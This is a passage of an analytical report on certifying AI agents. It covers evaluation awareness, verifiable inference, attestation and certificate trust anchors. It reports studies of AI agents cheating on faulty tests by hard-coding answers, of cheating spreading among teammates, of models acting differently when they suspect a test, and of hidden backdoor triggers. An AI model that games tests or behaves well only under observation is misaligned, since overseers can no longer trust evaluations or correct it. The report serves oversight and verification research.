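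An evaluator therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a standard amount. More tests of the same kind don't help either. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with an example in which one agent follows a rule every time in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, while another follows it half the time in both. An evaluator who averages over an equal mix of settings gives both agents a score of one half, however many runs there are. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to measure the two settings separately, and that requires a setting the agent can't distinguish from real use.

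Their worked example shows how wrong a certificate could be. Suppose a certifier accepts agents that deceive people at most 10 per cent of the time, and tests find that an agent does so 5 per cent of the time. If other evidence suggests that testing suppresses deception by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25 per cent, and the agent should not have been certified.

Some evaluators have already declined to draw conclusions from such tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from one set of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities for blackmail and murder. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* mentions an outside evaluator that would not issue an assessment of another leading model for the same reason.

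Making tests more realistic is only a partial solution, because a realistic setting doesn't help if the task itself reveals that it is a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study (2026)*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many dangerous situations arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. A model could reasonably suspect that any such task is a test. Northgate is better placed because its evaluator can imitate ordinary shopping quite closely.

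*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes another approach, in which OpenAI researchers remove identifying details from recent user conversations and have a new model continue them. Because most of the material is genuine, the model has few signs that it is being tested. But user conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get them. The developer, who has the most to gain from a good result, therefore often holds the best evidence about behaviour.

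Behaviour is even harder to verify when someone has designed the model to fool an evaluator. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a trigger in it that no feasible amount of testing will find.

### When behaviour changes and nothing else does

Even if Northgate's agent passes an honest and realistic test, its behaviour can later change because of something it reads, while its key, model and instructions stay the same. Control of a web name, by contrast, usually changes through an event that leaves a record.

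Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading commercial models and 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

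Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, in which any code that passed the visible tests was automatically labelled as accepted. The cheating rate was 4 per cent among agents that saw only honest work in the file and 94 per cent among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. An evaluator who had tested these agents one at a time would have seen a model that mostly followed the rules.

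Even less than a teammate's example could lead agents to cheat. Vaid told some agents working alone that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. That sentence was true and didn't mention cheating, but 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading it. Only 4 of 68 cheated in a team setting with an empty file and without the sentence.

Rejecting a cheat only partly kept other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. Perhaps an accepted cheat shows agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and a rejected one still shows them how. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they arrived early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the file had no labels, compared with 82 per cent when it already marked the cheat as accepted.

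How long the change lasts is less clear. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, even with an empty file, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference shrank to 39 against 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. This suggests that Northgate could, as a precaution, start a fresh instance for every purchase so that the agent doesn't carry what it picked up at one shop to the next.

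Models also differed greatly. In each of 84 trials, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. That record is impressive, but by the rule of three it is compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 3.6 per cent. It also isn't evidence that the developer's other models behave as well. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

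The experiments all used programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often a purchasing agent would pick up bad habits. Cases from outside the laboratory are hard to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits suggested by other agents on a message board. It adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged bad behaviour more than caused it.

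A good agent's behaviour can change sharply even when nothing a certifier would normally record has changed. OpenClaw's behaviour apparently changed in a similar way because of Summer Yue's large inbox. Evaluators can add teammates, long histories and large inboxes to their tests, and Vaid recommends that they let agents see one another's graded work. But they can't test every combination an agent will meet.

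### Narrower claims

One reply is that certifiers should claim less. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims by how well they hold up when tests differ from real use. A claim that an agent can do something holds up easily. If Northgate's agent leaks a card number in a test, it is capable of leaking one, whatever it usually does.

An upper limit can also still hold in ordinary use if there is good reason to think the test brings out more failures. Suppose evaluators repeatedly try to trick the agent and it leaks in 1 per cent of purchases. If ordinary sellers are more honest than the evaluators, the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Claims about how often something happens are weaker, because the rate may differ outside the test. Claims that some bad behaviour stays below a limit are the weakest of all if the agent could be suppressing it under observation.

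This makes certification awkward, because evidence of danger is fairly robust but customers mostly want evidence of safety. Narrow claims also leave more work to the reader. An evaluator can honestly sign "No leaks in 30,000 simulated purchases, with these 40 attack methods", but a shop then has to decide whether the simulation resembles its own business.

### Proofs about parts of a system

Formal verification offers stronger assurance. A person or program writes a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, and a computer checks every step. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI. Its framework needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the effects people will accept. A verifier then produces a proof, or a weaker quantitative guarantee,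 that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The proposal would solve the problem of untested inputs, since a proof can cover infinitely many cases. AI systems have also become much better at writing machine-checked proofs since 2024, so the labour of proving is less of an obstacle. The world model is harder, because to prove that Northgate's agent never causes a leak, someone would have to describe what every shop might do with the data it receives and how dishonest sellers might phrase their requests. If that description is wrong, the agent can still leak data even when the proof is flawless.

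Proving something about the ordinary software around the model is more realistic. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to prompt injection. In the system it describes, one model writes a short program from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from web pages. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before passing data to any tool. Text on a web page can influence the information the second model extracts, but it can't add steps to the program.

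A rule for Northgate could be that card numbers go only to a named payment processor. A certifier could examine the software that enforces this rule, and perhaps verify it formally, without predicting what either model will do. The guarantee depends on somebody writing good rules, and it wouldn't stop a web page from giving the agent a false price. The system also completes somewhat fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. But certifiers have a reasonable chance of checking that the software never passes a card number to any other recipient, because that is a claim about a fixed piece of code.

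### Limits outside the agent

A business can also protect itself without knowing the agent's character. In *Know Your Agent*, Tom Loosemore (2026), a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, recommends that public services and established companies first check any evidence the agent carries of who sent it and what the customer allowed. He also recommends that they apply their own safeguards before any action with serious consequences, such as a spending cap, a fresh request for the customer's confirmation, a receipt, and a way to undo the action.

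These limits work even if a dishonest seller has taken control of the agent or the agent has no certificate. Loosemore thinks uncertified agents will be common, because an agent that operates a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. Chan and colleagues argue that an agent's ID is useful only if others recognise it, while tools that let people intervene in an agent's actions or reverse them help even if hardly anyone else has them.

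Having the payment processor enforce Northgate's spending limit is clearly better than relying on a behavioural certificate. The processor should probably add a daily limit, since a hijacked agent could place twenty orders of 490 dollars each.

Northgate could also make leaks less harmful by giving the agent a payment token that works once, at one shop and up to a fixed amount, so that the agent never sees the real card number. A thief who obtained the token could do little with it.

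Limits don't remove every reason to ask about behaviour. A delivery address or a firm's purchasing plans may be valuable to a competitor, and they can't be cancelled after a leak the way a bank card can. If customers must confirm every order, they may stop reading the requests, and they lose much of the convenience they wanted from an agent. Loosemore notes that the promising early examples come from payments, and doesn't yet know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing. A refund can fix a mistaken purchase much more fully than it can fix a mistaken medical decision.

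### Checking the work instead of the worker

For some tasks, the customer can check the result instead of the agent, without having to trust the agent's developer, its evaluator or a certifier. Someone who has an agent order ten office chairs can compare the order with the request, look up the price elsewhere and cancel if something is wrong.

Checking an agent's results can verify its behaviour only when checking is much easier than doing the task and any fault shows in the result. A customer whose agent buys chairs can confirm the price in a minute, but would need to repeat the whole search to know that there wasn't a better offer. If the agent leaked the customer's card number, inspecting the chairs wouldn't reveal it.

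The check itself also has to be reliable. In Vaid's experiments, one of the visible tests meant to check the work was faulty, so it rejected correct code and accepted cheating. Vaid suggests that a system should label work as accepted only after it has also passed hidden tests. An agent's report on its own work is a poor substitute for a reliable check, as Zhang's example of the deleted test shows.

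### What Northgate could honestly certify

The identity claim can be verified. A CA can establish that Northgate controls a web name or a key today, and the usual company checks can link Northgate to a legal entity. The permission claim can also be verified, because the customer or the payment processor can confirm the 500-dollar limit and will know if someone changes it.

The composition claim is also either true or false at present, but to check it, a shop needs evidence of what is running now, perhaps from the computer's processor itself.

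The test result still shows how the agent behaved during the test. An evaluator can make the result more useful by reporting how it chose the test purchases, which attacks it tried, whether other agents were present, and how it checked whether the agent recognised the test. A shop may reasonably prefer an agent with such a record to one without it.

A certifier cannot verify the claim "The agent will not leak payment data", because it cannot check all future inputs, and the agent could pass an honest test and then behave differently in a real shop. Northgate could instead ask a certifier to confirm that its agent receives only single-use payment tokens. That is a claim about how Northgate built the system, and the tokens would protect the customer's card even if the agent misbehaved.

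## Tying a certificate to the agent that is actually running

On 1 October an evaluator finished 30,000 test purchases with Northgate's agent and found no leaks. In November an agent instance presents a shop with a certificate containing this result. The evaluator tested one combination of model, instructions, tools and memory. The shop has to decide whether this instance is the same combination.

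A website only has to prove that it holds the certified key, because its certificate shows little more than that the key's holder controls the domain name. If the shop tries the same check on the agent, Northgate's server signs a random number from the shop, which shows that the shop is talking to someone who holds Northgate's key. The server could then pass the shop's web page to the model the evaluator tested or to a smaller one at a tenth of the price. The signature is valid either way, because the model plays no part in making it.

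If Northgate rents a model over the internet, it may not know which model answers. In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic notes that users cannot check whether a reply came from the promised model or from one that a routing service secretly substituted to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) acknowledges that substitution can also be unintentional. So the shop depends on the honesty of both Northgate and its suppliers.

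### Hashes of the model and its tools

The easiest remedy is to put hashes in the certificate. The evaluator hashes the weights, instructions and tool list it tested, and the certifier signs the hashes together with the test result. Anyone who later obtains the files can hash them and check that they are the ones tested, since nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

But the shop doesn't have the files, and even if the right file is on Northgate's disk, Northgate may be running a different one. Northgate could sign a statement that it is running the listed model. In *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for checking commercial AI services, Song (2026) dismisses such receipts as statements "by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Also, if Northgate compresses the weights to save memory, the hash changes completely, and nobody can tell from it whether the agent's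 behaviour changed a little or a lot.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) builds a full agent certificate around hashes. Zhou worries that agents can now pick up new tools while running, for instance from a plug-in marketplace, without affecting their credentials. An agent approved for writing and testing code might acquire a web browser, and its certificate would still be valid.

Besides a name and a key, Zhou's certificate therefore gives the model's provider, name and version. It lists every tool with its version, permissions and hash, and includes a single hash of the whole list. It limits what the agent may pass on to the sub-agents it certifies, which can never have wider powers than its own. It also records how closely a rerun of the agent should reproduce its output.

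When the agent requests access, the verifier checks the signatures, computes the hash of the agent's current tool list and compares it with the hash in the certificate. If Northgate added a currency converter on Tuesday, the hashes differ and the verifier refuses access. The agent can't pay for anything until a responsible person or organisation approves the new list and signs a new certificate.

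Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates would need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than 100 microseconds. The computation is trivial, but somebody also has to decide whether each change is acceptable. Zhou suggests reducing this work with automatic renewal and wildcard entries, which accept, for example, any release of version 2 of a search tool. A wildcard admits code that nobody had seen when the certificate was signed, so it weakens the protection the hash was supposed to provide.

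Zhou tested the scheme on a research assistant with a coordinator and four specialist agents, all running Claude models. The scheme detected all seven staged attacks, which included adding a tool, replacing a tool's code under the same name, and using Claude Haiku 4.5 where the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhou's analysis, a standard login protocol and ordinary activity logs would have caught none of them. The scheme raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack, and its checks added about 10 milliseconds to a job that took a minute.

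This is useful and adds little overhead for a company that wants to control its own agents, but it helps an outsider less. Zhou's software ran the whole assistant and could detect which tools and models the agents used, whereas a shop would have to compute the hash from whatever tool list Northgate sent it. The certificate also identifies the model only by provider, name and version, so Northgate could report the right name while calling another model.

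### Asking the processor

Remote attestation replaces Northgate's word with a signed statement from the computer's hardware. It uses a protected area called an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which the rest of the machine can't read or interfere with. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe how an outsider can check what an enclave is running:

1. As the enclave starts, a secure chip hashes the firmware and the software image it loads.
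2. The software inside the enclave creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one there.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the new public key, using a private key of its own that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.
4. The outsider verifies the signature with the hardware maker's public key, compares the hashes with those of an approved image, and encrypts its messages so that only this enclave can read them.

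Unlike in the shop's first attempt, proof of possession is evidence of what is running, because the enclave's private key exists only inside software that the chip has measured.

Schnabl and colleagues use enclaves for the test as well. A developer usually won't give its weights to an evaluator, and an evaluator has good reason to withhold its test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. In an attestable audit, both sides encrypt their material and send it to an enclave. The enclave hashes the model, the test code and the questions, runs the test and releases only the overall score. A signed statement linking the score to the hashes goes into a public log.

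A second enclave then serves customers. It loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the audit statement, and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, the customer's prompt, the reply and the audit score. A shop that received such a statement with an order would know that the tested model had produced the order. To cover the whole agent, Northgate would also have to put the instructions and the tool list inside the measured software, because otherwise it could rewrite the instructions without changing the model.

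The prototype was slow. It ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processor (GPU), and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU server. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The missing GPU accounts for most of that ratio, since the same kind of processor without an enclave still cost $2.61. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of around five times with GPUs that support attestation, but when they wrote, such GPUs could not yet be combined to run larger models. Song adds that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to some other AI chips, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

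The prototype also shows how an attestation can be accurate and still mislead. Under the protocol, an enclave can certify that a compressed model was made from the original, so the developer can deploy the original and cite the compressed model's audit. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the original. The attestation proves only where the compressed model came from, so someone would still have to test whether the two models protect card numbers equally well.

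A shop that relies on attestation has a new trust anchor, the hardware maker. Its check ends at the maker's public key, just as a browser's check ends at a root certificate. If someone steals the maker's signing key, or the maker signs for a chip that doesn't protect its contents, the shop will accept false statements about every agent that uses the system. According to Song, the relying party must trust the maker's root keys, its firmware and its defences against side channels (leaks through things like timing). In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon supplied both the enclave technology and the data centre, so trust in the prototype depends heavily on one company.

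Researchers broke such protections in 2025. Intel and AMD responded that these products are not designed to withstand attacks requiring physical access to the machine. That limitation is serious here because the shop may be worried about the person who has that access. An attestation is weak evidence if Northgate keeps the server in its own office and is determined to cheat. It is better evidence if Northgate rents the server from a cloud company with no stake in the purchase.

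Running the same audit on hardware from several makers would let each relying party choose which maker to trust. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy but puts the weights and test questions at greater risk, since breaking any one enclave could expose them.

### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs, which here are the model's weights. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, and its security depends on mathematical assumptions instead of a chip maker's keys.

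*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies cryptographic proofs to test results. The developer translates the model into a list of equations that all hold only if every step of the computation was correct. It publishes a hash of the weights and runs the test as usual. For each answer, it then produces a proof that weights with this hash gave that answer. Together, the proofs show that the score is genuine. A customer can later demand the same kind of proof for a reply they received and compare its hash with the published one.

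Because proofs take so long, South and colleagues suggest delivering the reply at once and the proof later, or proving only the replies that somebody challenges. If Northgate used an untested model for a tenth of its purchases, 30 random challenges would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of exposing it, but they would probably miss a single substitution.

In 2024 the method was practical only for very small models. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one step of a language model with 250,000 parameters, and a model takes one such step for every token it writes. A system called zkLLM handled ordinary language models the same year, and two much faster systems, Anthropic's FlashProve and Sable, appeared in November 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the latter and compares it with FlashProve.

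| System | Parameters in the model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | about 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1 second for about 111 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | Yes |

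These proofs are still slow to produce. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and Song puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times. But Solberg calculates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. That is little compared with the price of ten office chairs, although an agent may read many times 4,096 tokens while comparing shops.

A harder problem is that both systems prove something slightly different from what companies normally run. GPUs usually work with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can depend on the order of the calculations, while a proof needs exact arithmetic. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version of one model picks a different next token from the original at 13.7 per cent of positions, and FlashProve's version of its model does so at 6.8 per cent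 in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If the evaluator tested the whole-number version and Northgate ran it for customers, the proof and the test result would be about the same model. Northgate might lose little by this, since Sable's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks.

The proofs also differ in what they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. It doesn't check the random choices models often make between likely words, and it doesn't detect whether somebody has cut a reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops. However, its proofs reveal some information about the model, and an observer could recover secret weights after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg therefore recommends Sable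 for models whose weights are already public.

Other designs save time by checking only part of the computation. Song's system runs the original model unchanged and checks random pieces of the computation, allowing for rounding. At its default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks even less, opening only a path through the network for inspection. For the 7-billion-parameter model that took zkLLM 388 seconds, it needs about 6 milliseconds to commit to the computation and far less to produce each opening. Such spot checks could be enough for a shop that mainly fears a wholesale switch to a cheaper model, because a switch affects nearly every piece of the computation.

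### Running the computation again

Someone who has the model can also rerun it on the recorded input and compare the outputs. This requires the weights, the complete text the model received, and the seed, a number that determines its random choices. Song objects that customers of a closed commercial model never have all three. The model's developer is the natural choice to run this check on Northgate's agent, since it has the weights and may not care whether Northgate looks good.

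Rerunning a model on the same input doesn't always produce the same output. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times and always chose the most likely next word, yet produced 80 different outputs because of small rounding differences. The paper's method therefore tolerates a few mismatches. Rerunning the same model with a shared seed reproduces more than 98 per cent of the tokens, according to Zhou, while a different model's output soon diverges from the record. The provider does no extra work because the text it has already delivered serves as the evidence, and the checker can rerun a random sample of replies.

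An operator could cheat by handing over a false record of the input. In Zhou's scheme, whoever sends something to an agent signs a hash of it. The shop would sign a hash of the page it showed Northgate's agent, so Northgate could not later substitute a different page to explain a strange order.

Reruns are much less reliable when the checker doesn't control the hardware and the seed. Zhou sent 100 prompts to nine commercial models, ten times each, and measured the share of characters that matched at the same position. Two outputs from the same model matched at 54 per cent of positions on average, and outputs from different models at 11 per cent. The same-model average ranged from 99 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 17 per cent for Kimi K2.5. This measure can give similar texts a low score, because one extra word near the start shifts every character after it.

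The best cut-off Zhou found was 14.6 per cent, barely below Kimi's average. Even at that cut-off, the rates of false accusations and missed substitutions add up to about 43 percentage points. A certifier should therefore not withdraw a certificate because of one failed comparison.

Larger samples work better. Zhou also trained hidden triggers into three open models and compared their ordinary output with that of the originals. Ten prompts exposed the altered model about 99 per cent of the time, and 25 prompts did so every time. The altered models were easy to catch because the training had drastically changed their ordinary output, and Zhou accepts that a subtler attacker might be harder to detect.

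The calculation behind the rule of three also applies here. After n clean reruns, one can be 99 per cent confident that the model departs from the original on at most 1 − 0.01^(1/n) of similar prompts, which is 8.8 per cent for 50 reruns. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand would pass all 50 about 95 per cent of the time.

When agents work in a chain and nobody can check one of them, every agent after it relies on unchecked output. Suppose Northgate's agent gets its list of suppliers from another company's agent. A rerun can show that Northgate's agent handled the list correctly, but the list may have come from an unapproved model. Zhou recommends that the agents in the middle of a chain use models whose output is easy to reproduce.

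### Testing the service from outside

A customer without the provider's cooperation can only send prompts and study the replies. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for commercial AI services, found one method that a customer can use alone to check the model. Model equality testing compares replies from the service with replies from a trusted copy of the model to test whether both sets could plausibly come from the same source. With an average of ten replies per prompt, it detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4 per cent, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four.

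The customer needs a trusted copy for this. The survey notes that if the weights are secret, the customer can only compare the service with its own earlier replies, which may show that something has changed but not which model was running originally. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the service with a deployment the customer already trusts, such as the developer's own. Its test needs at most a few hundred tokens of output. The questions are drawn at the time of the audit from an open-ended supply of everyday questions, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise the test and switch to the proper model.

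Tests like these can miss a provider that sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which is the case *API-TAIL* (2026) considers. Honest providers also differ in their settings and standard instructions, so a fair test has to tolerate some variation. With that allowance, earlier tests had no power to detect a provider that substituted 10 per cent of replies in a sample of 200. API-TAIL instead looks for individual replies that are unusual for the promised model under any reasonable setting.

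Northgate could use these methods to check its model supplier, and a certifier could repeat them every month. But the shop sees only a few clicks and an order from an agent with long private instructions, and it can't ask the agent hundreds of everyday questions to find out which model it is running.

### What can change after signing

Even the strongest of these methods leaves out some things that affect what an agent does, most obviously its memory. Zhou excludes memory from the hash because it changes with every conversation, which would invalidate the certificate almost at once. But an agent can behave differently because of what it remembers, or because it has forgotten an instruction, as Summer Yue's agent apparently did. Schnabl and colleagues' design avoids part of the problem by starting every session in a fresh enclave with empty memory, but Northgate's customers would then have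 to explain every time which brands they dislike and where to deliver.

The certifier also can't check the web pages an agent will read after it is certified. If a prompt injection on a seller's page tricks the agent into placing a bad order, an attestation would still correctly show that the approved model was running, and a zero-knowledge proof would show that this model produced the order from that page. Zhou's signed records could help an investigator find the page, but the seller may already have the money by then.

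A certificate can miss changes to a closed remote tool. For an open-source tool, Zhou's certificate contains a hash of the code. For a closed one, it contains only a hash of the public description, which covers the tool's name, version and request format. If Northgate's agent relies on an outside price-comparison service, and the service's owner starts ranking shops by the commission they pay, the description stays the same and the hash still matches. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from what the proofs cover. Zhou suggests that rerunning old requests could reveal such a change, but prices also change daily for ordinary reasons, so a different answer would be weak evidence that the ranking method had changed.

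## Who decides which certifiers count

Suppose Northgate's agent presents a certificate with a valid signature and a recent test result, and an attestation shows that the tested software is running. The shop still needs a reason to believe the certifier. If it asks for a certificate about the certifier, it will need a reason to believe whoever signed that one. The chain can only end at a trust anchor, a certifier or key that the relying party accepts without further proof, and somebody has to choose the trust anchors.

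On the web, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla make nearly all of these choices through their root programmes. Users can edit the list of trusted certifiers on their own devices, but few do apart from companies, which often add a private certificate authority (CA) for internal sites. The maker of the operating system can also overrule the maker of the browser. According to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Apple's policies prevent Chrome on iPhones from using Google's own list (its root store).

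### How Google chooses for Chrome

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets Chrome's current rules. Its basic test is whether the value of a CA's root certificate to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of including it. A CA shows its value mainly by issuing certificates for websites that Chrome users visit. An honest, well-run CA that serves only one company's internal systems would probably fail, because including it would add a key that thieves could steal and would benefit almost no one outside the company.

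Google's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025) describes the procedure. The CA enters its audits and policies in the Common CA Database, which several root programmes share. After Google checks that the application is complete, the public can comment. Google then reviews everything in detail and announces a decision, with no deadline for doing so. It decides at its "sole discretion" and doesn't have to give reasons, so it can refuse a CA that meets every published requirement. Google also runs its own CA, Google Trust Services, which competes with some of the applicants.

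Version 1.8 also reduces what each CA on the list can put at risk:

- **Two roots per owner.** A CA owner that already has two or more root certificates in the store can add one only by giving up another. Owners with more than two had to submit a plan for cutting down by 15 June 2026, and the limit binds everyone from 15 September 2027, apart from temporary exceptions.
- **Fifteen years per key.** Google removes a root once its key is more than 15 years old. It is phasing this in, and keys from 2006 and 2007 were due to go in April 2026. An old key has had more time to leak, and its owner may have created it under weaker rules.
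- **One purpose per root.** A root in the store may serve only to authenticate websites. Google has been phasing out roots that also support uses such as secure email or software signing.

Google has some practical reasons to use its discretion carefully. If it removed a CA with millions of customers, Chrome would show warnings on millions of working sites, and users might well switch browsers. Google also listens to the CAs to some extent. According to its *Moving Forward, Together*, Google first proposed a seven-year limit for roots, then extended it to 15 years after hearing from CA owners and studying data on certificate use.

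A root programme benefits from being able to act on a series of small lapses before anyone can prove serious harm, which a court would not be allowed to do. This is tolerable partly because the people harmed when Google trusts a bad certificate authority (CA) are its own users, who can change browsers, though a rejected CA has far less recourse.

### Any trusted CA can certify any site

A CA in a root store can normally certify any website. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft's store included the Croatian CA Fina, so software that relied on the store would have accepted a Fina certificate for Northgate's site, even if Northgate had only ever dealt with DigiCert. Northgate can't solve this weakest-link problem by choosing a careful CA, because an attacker will look for a careless one.

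The risk grows with the number of CAs. If each of k CAs independently has probability q of signing a false certificate in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each of 50 certificate authorities (CAs) independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 39.5 per cent. With 25 CAs, it is about 22 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a root programme might reject a CA that seems quite reliable.

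One remedy is for the site's owner to list in the domain name system which CAs may certify the site. The CA/Browser Forum has required CAs to check for such a list since 2017. The check prevents honest mistakes, but a dishonest or hacked CA can ignore the list. Another remedy is a name constraint, which limits a CA to certain names, such as those ending in one country's suffix. The browser enforces the constraint, so it works even against a dishonest CA. Name constraints suit a government's CA much better than a commercial one with customers everywhere.

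The problem is different for behavioural certificates. A false identity certificate lets an impostor pose as Northgate, which may never have heard of the CA that signed it. A careless test result instead misleads the shops that accept the evaluator, and a shop can protect itself by accepting only evaluators it respects. Careful developers still lose business to competitors with cheaper certificates.

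Shops could also trust each certifier only for certain kinds of claim. A shop might accept a CA's word on who owns a key and a testing laboratory's word on what happened in 30,000 purchases, but no certifier's promise that an agent will never leak. This would match Chrome's rule of one purpose per root. Without such a limit, a firm that is good at checking company registrations could start signing test results, and shops would accept them because the firm was already on the list.

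### Europe's dispute over Article 45

Many Europeans have asked why a few mostly American organisations should decide which CAs the world trusts. The EU's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification and signatures, provides for qualified website authentication certificates, which name the organisation behind a site, as Extended Validation certificates do. They come from CAs that a member state supervises and includes on an official list. Browsers were free to ignore that list, but in 2021 the European Commission proposed changing Article 45 of the regulation to make them recognise the certificates.

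Supporters, including the Commission and European CAs, argued that people should be able to see who runs a website. State-approved CAs already faced audits, public supervision and legal liability, and supporters thought it wrong that a private company could overrule a state's approval without giving reasons. Browser makers had also recently hidden the company names that Extended Validation certificates provided.

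Mozilla and several hundred security researchers warned in open letters that a government with influence over an approved CA could obtain a certificate for any site and use it to intercept traffic, including that of people in other countries. Poor supervision in one member state would therefore expose users in all of them. The draft also limited browser makers' ability to add their own security requirements, and the critics feared that browser makers would have to wait for official permission to remove a dangerous CA.

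The final text, which the EU adopted in 2024, is a compromise. Browsers must recognise qualified certificates and display the identity data in a user-friendly way, and nobody may impose mandatory requirements on the certificates beyond those in the regulation. Under Article 45a, a browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach may take precautionary measures against particular certificates. It must then notify the Commission, the supervisory body and others. If the supervisory body investigates and lets the CA keep its qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

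A recital, part of the introduction that guides interpretation, adds that the duty doesn't affect browser makers' freedom to secure connections in the way they consider most appropriate. The critics would have preferred this in the articles, which carry more legal weight.

The European standards body ETSI has described a technical compromise. A site can secure its connection with an ordinary certificate from a CA approved by the browser maker, and present the qualified certificate separately to show the company's name. Browser makers would still control which CAs can secure connections, while the state would decide which ones can vouch for a company's identity.

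The same dispute could arise over certifiers of AI agents. A payment network or large marketplace may consider a state-licensed certifier careless, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the network or marketplace must accept that certifier's certificates anyway. The Article 45 debate suggests that lawmakers should at least settle in advance who can suspend a certifier in an emergency, and for how long.

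### Candidates for agents

A certifier has to know a great deal about agents. The body that decides which certifiers count, as a root programme does, mainly has to know about certifiers, and it needs enough power that certifiers suffer if it drops them. An organisation that did both jobs would be judging its own work.

| Candidate | Knowledge and access | Motive | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
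| AI developers | Know the model best, but may not see how a customer has set up the agent | Want a good reputation, and also want to sell | Customers, courts and regulators |
| Platforms and payment networks | See transactions, fraud and complaints, but little else the agent does | Lose money through fraud, but may favour their own agents | Competition authorities and, to a limited extent, shops |
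| Government institutes | Have expert testers and some secret information, but often need the developer's consent | Protect the public, under political pressure | Ministers and legislatures |
| Accredited auditors | Know how to examine controls and records, with access that a contract defines | Want to keep both clients and accreditation | Accreditation bodies and courts |
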